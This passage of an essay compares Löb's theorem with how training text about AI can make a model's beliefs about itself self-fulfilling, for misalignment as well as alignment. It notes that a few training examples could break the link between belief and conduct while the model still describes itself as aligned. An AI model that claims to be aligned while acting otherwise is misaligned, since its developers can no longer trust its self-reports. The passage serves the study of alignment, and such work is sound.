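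The link is also weaker than Löb's theorem. In the theorem, proving the conditional is enough to prove A, and no one has to supply the belief first. In training, the conditional might be true of a model that never reads the documents and never becomes aligned. The effect of training is also a matter of degree, such as a fall from 45% to 9%, and more training can reverse it. Löb's theorem concerns one fixed theory, and later events can't undo its proof of A.

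In both cases, a belief can help make itself true. This works as well for misalignment as for alignment, which worries Turner.

A better formal comparison is the equation A ↔ □A in plain KD45, where the axioms leave open whether the system is aligned and training text could settle it. A developer who relied on this equation would have to retest the model's conduct after every round of training, because a few examples could break the link between belief and conduct while the model still described itself as aligned.
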